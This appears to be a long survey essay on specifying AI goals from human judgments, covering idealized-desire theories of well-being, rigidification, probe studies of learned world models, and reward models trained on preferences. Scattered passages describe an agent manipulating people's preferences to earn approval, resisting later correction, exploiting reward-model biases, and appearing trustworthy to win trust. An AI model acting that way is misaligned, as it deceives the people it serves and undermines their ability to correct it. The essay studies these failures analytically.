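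Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) as the goal of a powerful AI. It applies idealization to humanity as a whole. He illustrates a single person's volition with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly guesses it is in box A will choose box A, but in a sense she wants box B. The AI would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree. People's wishes about how to carry out the extrapolation would count too.

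Paul Christiano's proposal for *indirect normativity* (2012) seeks a definition precise enough to write down as mathematics. The designer collects a large record of one person's behaviour or brain activity. The simplest programs that reproduce the record then define how she would behave in other situations. The designer imagines her in a simple virtual environment with an extremely powerful computer, where she can think for as long as she likes and simulate other people to help her. The AI's goal is to maximize the utility function she would eventually write down. Nobody could run this process, so the AI has to reason about its probable result, just as a mathematician can know something about a number without being able to compute it.

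### One person and all the lives she could lead

A fully informed advisor has to know what each possible life would be like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. A description can't convey some experiences to a person who has never had anything like them, so the advisor might have to live each life herself. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel uses the example of a first kiss, both here and in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Someone who has already had many of her possible first kisses can't experience the next one as if she had never kissed anyone. She could forget each life before starting another, but then she may judge the lives differently at different stages, and it is unclear how to combine those judgments.

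Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, choosing between lives differs from choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because eating licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

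Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the difficulty in terms of points of view. To compare two ways of experiencing an event, the advisor would have to occupy both points of view at once, but experiencing the event from one rules out experiencing it from the other. Shemmer thinks the argument defeats the usual form of Railton's view, but not the version he considers coherent.

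Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine such an advisor, not that one is impossible. Her argument also applies only when "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. It might not apply if the advisor only had to know everything the person could know. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed-desire accounts of well-being the most plausible available, although he thought serious objections remained.

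The objection is also less damaging for some of the judgments that utility translation needs. An agent choosing between two plans for guarding a vault has to compare only their likely results, not every life the vault's owner could lead. Those results may differ only in whether the diamond is still there, and the owner can imagine both well enough. But an AI whose plans would change what kinds of people exist would face the comparisons that Sobel and Rosati describe. An advisor might be unable to rank some of those outcomes, while a utility function has to assign each of them a number.

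### Whether her advice has authority

In her other objection, Rosati grants that the advisor could exist but argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand the discomfort this causes them. If the woman lacks empathy herself, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

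Rosati also objects that the full-information account identifies a person with her present motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those ideals can count among her motivations. A model of the woman would then have to include any wish she has to become more considerate, even if that wish rarely affects what she does.

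Shemmer asks what standards the advisor should use. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. The cleaning would promote John's goals, and we learn little from his wish about what is good for the neighbour. The advisor may likewise have different goals from the person she advises. If she wants a life of leisure for herself and a life of hard work for him, it doesn't follow that hard work is good for him.

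Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what Railton set out to define. Another suggestion is that she should want for the person whatever she wants for herself, except for things he wouldn't enjoy. For example, she may have learned to appreciate expensive wine but know that he would enjoy it too little to justify the price. Shemmer objects that this again relies on ideas of pleasure and well-being.

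He proposes instead that the advice must be reasonable and that the person must in principle be able to accept it, at least on the word of someone he has good reason to trust. Suppose the advisor undergoes a religious conversion that her information permits but doesn't require. She may then want him to convert too, but he has no good reason to agree, so her wish should not count. Shemmer argues that an account with these restrictions is coherent but no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

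For a designer, this means that assuming a fully informed advisor doesn't determine which verdicts to predict. Two models of the advisor can contain the same facts about the world and still predict different verdicts because they differ in how the advisor feels about the person she advises.

### Why a subjectivist should idealize

On a *subjectivist* theory of well-being, something is good for a person because she desires it. But people often desire things that turn out badly for them. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. Subjectivists have therefore mostly appealed to the desires a person would have if she were better informed. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues that they have no good reason to do so.

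Sobel sets out the argument with an analogy to a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Likewise, if informed desires are better at tracking what is good, then what is good doesn't depend on desires, and subjectivism is false. But if desires determine what is good, the ones people already have should be good enough.

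A subjectivist could answer that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch replies that one could construct many theories with plausible results, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Subjectivists have a rationale for using actual desires, but doing so gives the wrong answers. If they idealize to get better answers, they lose that rationale.

Sobel thinks there is a rationale for idealizing. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, an experimenter might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each and vary their order. The experimenter can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win. The precautions help the taster track a fact that exists beforehand, but that fact is what each flavour tastes like, not which is best. Information about a life likewise gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing.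 Without it, Sobel argues, her desire is in a sense for the option as she falsely imagines it, not as it is.

This account fits the vault well. When a woman sees a convincing fake on a screen and approves, she believes the diamond is genuine and is approving of the outcome she imagines. Telling her about the swap doesn't impose anyone else's idea of value on her.

*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* continued the dispute in a reply to Sobel. It starts from the observation that philosophers who base normative facts on people's responses rarely count every actual response.

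Even if Sobel is right, his rationale supports only idealizations that tell people what an outcome would be like, and perhaps those that improve their ability to imagine it. Several of Yudkowsky's conditions go further. Someone who becomes more like the person she wishes to be, or who grows up in different company, may come to want different things without having been wrong about any outcome. A designer who includes these changes needs another reason for them, for example that people themselves want their wishes interpreted this way.

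Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute philosophers who admit that they are revising ordinary thinking about value instead of describing it. A designer could take the same position, since she needs a target that works well enough and doesn't have to claim that idealized judgments are what "good" has always meant.

### Recorded verdicts and idealized ones

Let $J$ be the verdict an evaluator gives about an outcome and $J^*$ the verdict she would give under ideal conditions. A designer can estimate $P(J \mid x)$ for each state $x$ from recorded verdicts. But if the evaluator sees only a camera image, the minimal statistic for $J$ takes the same value whether the vault holds the diamond or a fake. The minimal statistic for $J^*$ distinguishes the two cases if the ideal conditions include knowing what is in the vault, as the inspector who opens it does.

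Idealization can remove distinctions as well as add them, so a summary that predicts $J^*$ may not keep every distinction people already make in $J$. Suppose a shopper rates cartons of eggs, which have brown or white shells and come from hens that live outdoors or in cages. At first she sees only the shells and prefers brown ones. Then she learns how the hens live and rates outdoor eggs above caged ones, still with a slight preference for brown shells. On further reflection, she realises that she liked brown shells only because advertisements had led her to associate them with outdoor hens, and she stops caring about the colour.

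| Carton | Rating from the shells alone | Rating once she knows how the hens live | Rating after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown shells, outdoor hens | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| White shells, outdoor hens | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Brown shells, caged hens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| White shells, caged hens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Information splits the two original cells into four, and reflection merges these into two. The final cells do not refine the original ones, because the first summary records only shell colour and the last records only how the hens live.

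If the shopper's utility depends only on the hens, the last summary preserves it exactly with half as many cells as the middle one. But she may also like the look of brown eggs at breakfast. If the reflection removes this harmless preference, the last summary loses something she values. Information alone can also merge cells. Someone who prefers a branded painkiller to a cheap one may become indifferent after learning they are the same drug.

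A designer who isn't sure how much reflection to include can make the summary predict both $J$ and $J^*$. In this example, the shopper's first and final ratings together separate all four cartons. This summary is larger, though, and if the designer has to compress it, keeping information about shell colour again leaves less room for information about the treatment of the hens.

### Errors in the model of the idealization

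Nobody ever observes $J^*$. The designer has to use a model $M$ of how the person would judge under ideal conditions, and the summary merges two states when

$$P_M(J^* \mid x) = P_M(J^* \mid x').$$

If the model is wrong, the summary merges the wrong states. Suppose the designer's model correctly predicts that the shopper will stop caring about shell colour, but also predicts that she won't care about the hens. All four cartons then share one cell. If they are equally common and outdoor eggs have a utility of 1 and caged eggs 0, every carton gets a translated utility of 1/2. The designer would probably notice a mistake like this with recorded verdicts, when the next ones arrived, but there is no record of idealized verdicts to check the model against.

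Being unsure about the model does less damage than being certain of a wrong one. Suppose the designer gives a probability of only 0.05 to the correct theory, on which the shopper approves of outdoor eggs and disapproves of caged ones. She gives 0.95 to a theory on which the shopper is equally likely to approve or disapprove whatever happens to the hens. The predicted chance of approval is then

$$0.05 \cdot 1 + 0.95 \cdot 0.5 = 0.525$$

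for outdoor eggs and 0.475 for caged ones. These numbers differ, so an exact summary still separates the two. An approximate summary could easily drop the distinction, which now provides about 0.002 bits of information about the verdict. It would provide a full bit if the designer were certain of the correct theory.

Uncertainty can do more harm when the theories give opposite verdicts. Suppose a town must decide whether to dam a river, and the designer thinks reflection is equally likely to lead people to favour the dam or the wild river. Each outcome has a 1/2 chance of approval, so the minimal statistic merges them, although on either theory people would care a great deal which one occurs. The designer can avoid this by making the target the pair of theory and verdict. The two outcomes then give different joint probabilities, as the linked and unlinked coins did. But she would still need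 to find out which theory is right before the agent could choose.

People often know how their desires would change if they learned one more fact, and this gives some evidence about their idealized judgments. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton suggests extrapolating from such small changes, step by step, to full information. He warns that this assumes the order of the steps makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". The order does matter in Sobel's example of first kisses.

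Railton observes that giving someone the necessary information and abilities may change his psychology in other ways, just as any measuring instrument can interfere with what it measures. He says this calls for caution in attributing interests to people, but doesn't justify general scepticism about those interests.

A designer can also check a model of the idealization by its results. Railton expects that what A+ would want for A usually corresponds to what makes A better off. Another traveller, Tad, is as dehydrated as Lonnie but wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. If a model's advice repeatedly left travellers feeling worse, the designer would have reason to doubt the model. But this check is weakest where idealization matters most. For example, someone who owns a convincing fake diamond and never finds out may be as satisfied as the owner of a real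 one.

Railton argues that fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton calls these facts the *reduction basis*, and they explain the recommendation. With a general theory of how desires change with beliefs, one could work out Lonnie's interests directly from such facts, without consulting the imaginary advisor. An agent with a new world model could then replace a hypothetical verdict with facts about bodies and circumstances, which the model might already represent. But nobody has the general theory, and finding the right facts in the new model is still a translation. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also argues that it is hard for Railton's analysis to achieve all its goals.

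### Values that people cannot evaluate themselves

Idealization solves only one part of what Wentworth called the pointers problem. Researchers have since separated several difficulties that his essay brings together. The first, *amplified values*, is that people lack the capacity to evaluate everything they care about, so someone has to say what it would mean for them to do it better. The second, *ontology mismatch*, is that the AI may lack the variables to which those values refer. The third is that the values may be impossible to identify, because people's choices are compatible with many utility functions. The fourth is that the AI may have an incentive to change what people value.

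Wentworth's example of the hidden genocide illustrates the first of these difficulties. The person ranking the pictures would correct her mistake if she could inspect the whole world, so she needs more information. She doesn't need to revise her concept of genocide, which the AI may share.

The difficulties arise together when a person learns that something their reasons depend on doesn't exist. Suppose a woman tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors, and most of what she thinks about honesty, hard work and loyalty to her family refers to them. An AI might predict exactly how she would behave after learning that there are no ghosts. She might be bewildered, cling to the old rules or decide that honesty no longer matters. But she may not trust any of these reactions now, and may want to know what she would conclude if she were wiser. Full information produces the crisis, and only some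 further idealization could determine which response reflects her values.

A designer could also rely on people's actual judgments about whom to trust. A patient may believe that an experienced psychiatrist can assess his depression better than he can, even though he doesn't share all the psychiatrist's concepts. People could similarly judge whether an AI's estimates of something they value are more reliable than their own. The designer can record this judgment instead of predicting what they would think after unlimited reflection. The judgment helps only if they have good reasons for trusting the AI, because an AI that is skilled at appearing reliable would also win their trust.

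### Tying the target to people as they are now

People change their minds, and an agent can influence how. Suppose it can dam the river or leave it wild, and can also persuade the townspeople, who currently want the river left wild, to prefer the dam.

| Outcome | Approval of the people at that time | Approval of the people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| River wild, people unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Dam built, people unchanged | 0 | 0 |
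| Dam built, people persuaded | 1 | 0 |
| River wild, people persuaded | 0 | 1 |

A statistic that predicts the later approval doesn't distinguish a wild river that people love from a dam that they have been talked into loving. If changing people's minds is easier than protecting the river, an agent can gain by changing their minds. Idealization doesn't remove this incentive if the agent can change the attitudes from which the idealization starts. Railton defines what is good for someone at a given time by the facts about him at that time, so a change in Lonnie's constitution could change his interests. Railton acknowledges that changes in interests raise questions he doesn't pursue.

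*Rigidification* ties the definition to people as they now are:

$$x \text{ is good} \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{people as they are now would respond to } x \text{ in way } R \text{ under conditions } C.$$

The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a rigid expression refers to the same thing in every possible situation. When someone asks whether a dam would be good in a future where everybody has learned to love it, the formula refers to the responses people have today. The last column of the table follows this rule, so the agent gains nothing by persuading people. Christiano's proposal has a similar effect, because the record of the person is complete before the AI acts, so nothing the AI does later can change the utility function she would write.

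A rigidified target is mostly unobserved, even if it involves no extra information or reflection. Anyone who votes on the finished dam votes as she is at that time. If she has changed, her vote is no longer direct evidence of what her earlier self would have said, so the designer again has to rely on a model.

A drawback of rigidification is that people's later judgments may be better than the ones it fixes. Many people in the eighteenth century approved of slavery, and an agent tied to their judgments would have kept acting on them after society came to reject slavery. The designer can reduce this problem by fixing people's idealized judgments instead of their actual ones. If fuller information and careful argument would have turned those people against slavery, the agent could have opposed it from the beginning. But they might have needed experiences that the idealization leaves out, such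 as living among former slaves as equals, or their attitudes might have led them to approve of slavery even after careful reflection. In either case, rigidification would prevent the agent from adopting a correction that people later made themselves.

An agent that serves people as they were when it was switched on may also resist correction, trying to stop their later selves from changing its goal if their earlier selves would have wanted it to. A designer could instead have the agent serve people as they are at each moment. It would then gain nothing from changing their future views, as long as it judged every plan by the views they hold now. But its goal would shift whenever they changed their minds, so it might spend one year building the dam and the next taking it down.

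Rigidification treats all later changes of mind alike. To allow for moral learning without rewarding manipulation, the designer has to distinguish changes caused by evidence and good arguments from changes caused by pressure or deceit. She could ask people now which kinds of influence they would accept. They may say they want to hear about flood risk but don't want the agent to flatter them. Their answers would let the target change in ways they endorse, but the agent would have to recognise flattery in its new world model, and people may fail to foresee some kinds of manipulation.

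## Controlled experiments: what learned world models keep under different targets

The theory describes the best possible summary for each target. A neural network trained on the same target may keep more, because nothing forces it to discard the rest, or less, because training stops short of the optimum. To find out what networks keep, researchers build artificial worlds with known variables, train similar networks on different targets and examine their internal states.

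### Probes

A network's internal state, or latent state, is a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* estimates a known variable, such as the temperature of a room, as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The researcher leaves the trained network unchanged, finds the weights that work best on part of the data and tests the probe on the rest. If $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the probe's estimate and $\bar y$ the average, the probe's score is

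$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the probe is typically off by 1 degree, the score is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could itself compute the variable from raw information in the latent state. Researchers also compare the probe's score with controls. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave off-the-shelf language models symbols from a random process with hidden states. It fitted a probe for the probabilities of the hidden states at 1,000 positions in each sequence and tested it at 4,000 others. This probe scored higher than probes for shuffled or random probabilities.

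A high probe score doesn't always show what the network represents. In one of these processes, the hidden-state probabilities and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe can't be used to determine which of the two the network tracks.

A low probe score also does not prove that the information is missing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used a fixed, exactly reversible transformation to scramble the five numbers that describe a pole balanced on a cart. A linear probe then did poorly, but a small neural network recovered all five.

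### Four coordinates and a distractor

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, used linear probes to count the variables a world model stores. The model follows the design of DreamerV3, a system that compresses camera images into a latent state, predicts how that state will change, and reconstructs the images from it. Vakalis's artificial world has four slowly changing coordinates, which a fixed formula turns into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The image also contains a distractor, an irrelevant pattern that varies enough to dominate it. A linear probe on the image recovers the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so if they are missing from the latent state, the training left them out.

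The network has to reconstruct images and predict a target. In one version, the target is a single number, a fixed weighted sum of the four coordinates that acts as a reward or value. In the other, it is all four coordinates. With the same model, latent size, training budget and probe, the $R^2$ for the four coordinates together was 0.10 with the single number and 0.765 with the full target.

The first network had partly learned its own target, since a probe for the weighted sum scored 0.487. If the four coordinates are independent and vary equally, a network that stores only that sum, with that accuracy, should score about $0.487/4 = 0.12$ across all four, which is close to what Vakalis found.

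A utility function may depend on the missing combinations. Suppose the coordinates are the temperatures of four rooms and the target is their sum. Swapping the temperatures of a warm nursery and a cold study leaves the sum unchanged, so a utility that depends only on the nursery's temperature cannot be computed from the sum.

Vakalis cautions that this comparison isn't decisive, because the two versions also differed in how they encoded the target and in the part of the network that predicted it. In a cleaner test, Vakalis changed only the number of independent weighted sums in the target. The network stored as many coordinates as the target had sums, from one to four. A coordinate counted as stored if its probe beat the controls by a fixed margin. Giving a single sum more weight in training still led to only one stored coordinate, and shuffling the targets removed the effect.

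The same pattern appeared when the part of the model that normally predicts value had to make the predictions:

| Independent predictions | Coordinates stored | $R^2$ for all four coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

These are averages over three training runs. In one run with two predictions, a third coordinate passed some versions of the threshold. The total weight of the target grew with the number of predictions, which makes the sizes of the scores harder to compare. However, the test with a heavier single target suggests that weight alone doesn't add coordinates.

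Vakalis calls the number of independent predictions the *supervision rank*. If $L$ is the vector of coordinates, $\Sigma_L$ its covariance matrix and $U$ the matrix of weights that form the target, it is

$$r_{sup} = \text{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L U).$$

The training loss is a single number, but it can combine errors from several independent predictions. In this setting, a thousand evaluators who all report the same weighted sum would add no more coordinates than one evaluator. Separate scores for a repair's safety, cost and appearance could add as many as three.

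This count applies to Vakalis's linear targets. A single reward that depends nonlinearly on the coordinates can constrain several of them at once, and Vakalis leaves open how to count its predictions. Even for linear targets, the theory gives only an upper limit, and the exact match between predictions and stored coordinates is an experimental finding. The networks were small and the images artificial, so Vakalis makes no claims about natural images.

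In a further control, Vakalis rewarded the network for predicting the distractor pattern, and the probe then recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.874. The experiments can show which variables a target makes a network store, but not which variables matter, because Vakalis decided beforehand that the four coordinates were relevant and the pattern was not. To someone who valued the pattern instead, a network that stored the coordinates and dropped the pattern would have lost the relevant information.

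### Two ways around the latent state

A network can also predict a target without storing it in the latent state that the designer examines. Vakalis's model has a recurrent memory and a latent state that it samples at each step. When the model could use both to predict the target, it relied on the memory, and the sampled state held the distractor instead of the coordinates. Vakalis therefore made it predict from the sampled state alone. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict from both a latent state and the full history, where accurate predictions don't show that the latent state is informative. A designer who attached utility to such a state might be using a summary that the model doesn't use to make its predictions.

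Another approach is to keep the distractor out of the model. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) trained a network to reconstruct only the parts of the image it attended to, and guided that attention by also training the network to infer which action the agent had taken. The method performed about as well as DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and consistently better against distracting backgrounds. But such a target shares the weakness of the summaries that Rakelly and colleagues trained to infer actions, and the model could omit a passer-by's distress as part of the background.

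### What observations provide by themselves

The target mattered so much because the distractor crowded out the coordinates. In another of Vakalis's worlds, where each image showed all four coordinates clearly, networks stored all four whether they had no reward target, a single value or a full set of values. Networks also kept a cue that appeared only at the start of an episode, although the stored cue faded with time. They could infer a constant that no single image reveals, as one can infer friction from how things move.

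A target therefore adds only what the network hasn't already learned from its observations. Vakalis conjectures that the stored coordinates span everything supplied by the observations or the target, with any overlap stored once. Suppose the observations make a network store the temperatures of the kitchen and the study, and the target is people's judgments, which depend separately on the temperatures of the study and the nursery. The network would then store three temperatures, including the study's only once. Vakalis has not tested the conjecture, but if it holds, it would support training on observations and judgments together.

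### A variable worth 0.3 percent of the loss

In theory, a summary that predicts all future observations keeps every variable that affects them, however slightly. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found something close to this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks were trained only to predict the next token, yet a linear probe could read from them the information needed to predict the whole future. The researchers' explanation is that predicting the next token as well as possible requires this information.

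But a network can predict almost as well as possible without it. In another of Vakalis's worlds, one variable controls how strongly each reading from a certain sensor depends on the previous one. The variable can't be determined from any single reading, but a linear formula applied to products of successive readings recovers it with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Vakalis trained five networks to predict the next token in this world. Neither linear probes nor small neural networks could recover the variable from any part of the trained networks' states.

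Vakalis calculated that using the variable would have reduced the total prediction loss by only about 0.3 percent. A network trained to predict the variable as well, with the same architecture, data and number of training steps, stored it with an $R^2$ of 0.78. A second run memorized its training episodes instead, and succeeded only when Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight. Vakalis calls this analysis exploratory because it followed a planned test that failed to find the variable, and limits the conclusion to this one world and training method.

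This result matters for adding human judgments to the observations. If a judgment depends entirely on the camera image, predicting it requires no distinctions that an exact summary lacks. But training a real network to predict the judgment as a separate target might keep it from dropping a faint sign of distress that has little effect on the next image.

### Which evidence the network uses

Even when a probe finds a variable, the network may have inferred it from different evidence than the designer expects. Vakalis built a world in which individual images and the system's responses to known inputs over time both gave evidence about a parameter. Networks given only one source learned the parameter from it. Vakalis predicted that networks given both would rely on the source whose removal would raise the training loss more. Instead, they relied on the images in every run, even when removing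 the responses would have raised the loss more.

Vakalis found this by replacing one kind of evidence at a time with evidence from another episode and checking whether the probe's estimate changed. A designer would need a similar test to find out whether a network infers that the diamond is in the vault from the picture or from a scratch test, because a probe for "diamond" scores equally well in both cases until a fake appears.

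Networks trained with the same architecture, data and schedule can also differ in which variables they store. In a setting where networks were only just able to learn a parameter from the system's responses, nine of twenty such runs stored it. A designer who has examined one network therefore cannot assume that the next will keep the same variables.

The learning algorithm also affects what information an agent keeps. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared DQN, which learns the value of each action, with PPO, which learns a policy directly. On the same navigation task, the two performed about equally well but ignored different distinctions between states.

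### High reward without accurate prediction

If reward depended on an accurate world model, a designer could use an agent's success as evidence that its model keeps the right distinctions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this idea. They call a latent world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the model assigns to the true state $s$, $f$ the world's real dynamics and $\hat f$ the model's learned dynamics. The first condition is

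$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)),$$

which means that predicting in the latent space gives the same result as acting in the world and then encoding what happened. The second is that different true states always have different latent states.

To test the first condition, they encoded the start of an episode, ran the model forward with the recorded actions, and compared the predicted latent states with those it computed from what really happened. The score is an $R^2$ in percent, which they call *latent rollout consistency*. They trained three kinds of model on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 learns from images and rewards, TD-MPC2 from rewards without reconstructing images, and LeWM only from predicting its own latent states, after which a separate planner chooses its actions. In one task, the agent has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart:

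| Model and its input | Consistency after 10 steps | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

With images, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as with the true state, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were little better than guessing the average. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value estimates may compensate for the poor predictions. LeWM predicted accurately over 30 steps but earned little reward, because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps.

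They also found that probes can miss faulty dynamics. When they gave a planner the exact state but added noise to its predicted transitions, the probes remained perfect while its reward fell. An agent could assign the right utility to the present state and still choose badly because it predicted the wrong future states.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately chose simple, deterministic tasks and present their results as counterexamples, not as proof that every latent world model fails this way. They note that a faithful model would serve any task defined within its state space, because it separates all states. Translating a utility would still require defining it on those states. A state that suffices only to predict observations guarantees even less, as in Baisero and Amato's load-carrying task.

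### Predicting values instead of states

An agent may even plan better without accurate state predictions. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, trained a planner on recorded behaviour to reach any goal, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of cubes. If every step before reaching the goal costs 1, a state $d$ steps away has the value

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The records show how many steps lie between any two states on a path, so the values need no separate labels. Hu and Xu trained a model so that its predicted latent states gave the right value for each goal, without requiring them to match the states that actually followed.

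For comparison, they trained the same planner to predict the next latent state. Its prediction error was between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but its success rate didn't improve on any of four tasks. The rate fell from 78.4 to 28.0 percent on a task with several objects to manipulate, and from 79.2 percent to zero on a task with images of a single cube.

The drop to zero occurred because the network had learned a latent state that contained almost no information, which made it easy to predict. A constant summary likewise satisfies self-prediction perfectly. A standard safeguard against such uninformative states improved results for state prediction on the image tasks but did not close the gap with value prediction. The other task gives stronger evidence because the planner received the true state directly and couldn't lose information by encoding it. Even so, the comparison may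 favour value prediction, since only that version learned to estimate values from predicted states, as the planner must.

These results don't contradict Vakalis's finding about single values, because Hu and Xu's planner learned values for many goals, which can supply many independent predictions. They measured its success and prediction error but did not use probes to check which variables it kept. They also tuned the settings separately for each dataset.

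On some datasets, letting the planner search longer eventually lowered its success rate, even though the predicted value of its plans kept rising. Hu and Xu suspect that the search was exploiting errors in the learned model. An agent with a translated utility could exploit merged states in the same way, as in the vault example.

### Probes as translations

A linear probe translates a network's latent states into a variable the researcher already understands. If an old utility function depended on room temperature and a probe could recover the temperature from the agent's new model, the agent could apply the old function to the probe's output without anyone having to understand the latent states.

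But the designer needs examples with known temperatures to fit the probe. In these experiments, the simulator supplied those temperatures. For a diamond in a vault, people would have to label the examples, which leads to the same problem that Christiano and colleagues describe in training a reporter. A probe for whether the picture shows the diamond may fit the labels at least as well as a probe for whether the diamond is there.

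## Controlled experiments: reward models trained on human preferences

In most of the experiments above, a simulator supplied the target. A reward model is a representation whose target is human judgment. Raters supply that judgment by choosing the better of two responses that a language model gives to the same prompt.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the *backbone*. The backbone processes the prompt and a response, and a small linear layer turns its final hidden state into a single score (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

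### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, relates scores to choices. Each response $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers it to response $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p_i = e^{r_i}$, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

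$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response's reward is 2 higher than the other response's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on differences between rewards.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding any constant $c(x)$ to all the scores for that prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. Suppose two answers to a medical question score 3 and 1, and two limericks score 8 and 7. Scores of 103 and 101 for the medical answers would fit the raters' choices equally well, so the scores don't show that either limerick is better than either medical answer. A utility function has to make such comparisons whenever an agent's action determines which situation it ends up in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the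 score as a preference signal, which need not be a calibrated probability that an answer is correct.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a response's score is a minimal sufficient statistic for raters' preferences among responses to a given prompt. A minimal statistic gives two responses the same value when raters are equally likely to prefer each of them to any other response, which happens exactly when their scores are equal.

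When the model doesn't hold, the score can lose distinctions that raters make. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds. Matching each probability requires a score difference of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. A more detailed representation of the responses would not help, because no single number per response can reproduce the cycle.

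The label also omits the rater's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model has to infer from many comparisons which qualities decided them. In mathematics, where checking an answer takes symbolic work, it may learn to score solutions by how detailed they are.

### Over-optimization

After training the reward model, developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how responses usually improve at first, then deteriorate as the language model finds ones that score well without being good. They may become repetitive or excessively cautious. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this *over-optimization* varies with the scale of the reward model. The agent in the vault over-optimized in a similar way when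 it made fakes common.

The standard way to limit over-optimization is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty also limits how far the policy can improve.

Newer reward models still have weaknesses that a policy can exploit. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. On school mathematics problems, they compared wrong answers (about 184 words) with correct answers (about 171 words) and with padded versions of those correct answers (about 477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answers were unpadded, but often chose the padded correct answers over the wrong ones. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and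 sometimes ranked concise wrong answers above padded correct ones. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

### A bottleneck between the response and the label

Miao and colleagues attribute over-optimization partly to reward models that learn incidental features of their training comparisons. Their method, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck to filter these out. Let $X$ be the responses with their prompt, $Y$ the rater's choice and $S$ a compressed representation of $X$. InfoRM maximizes

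$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

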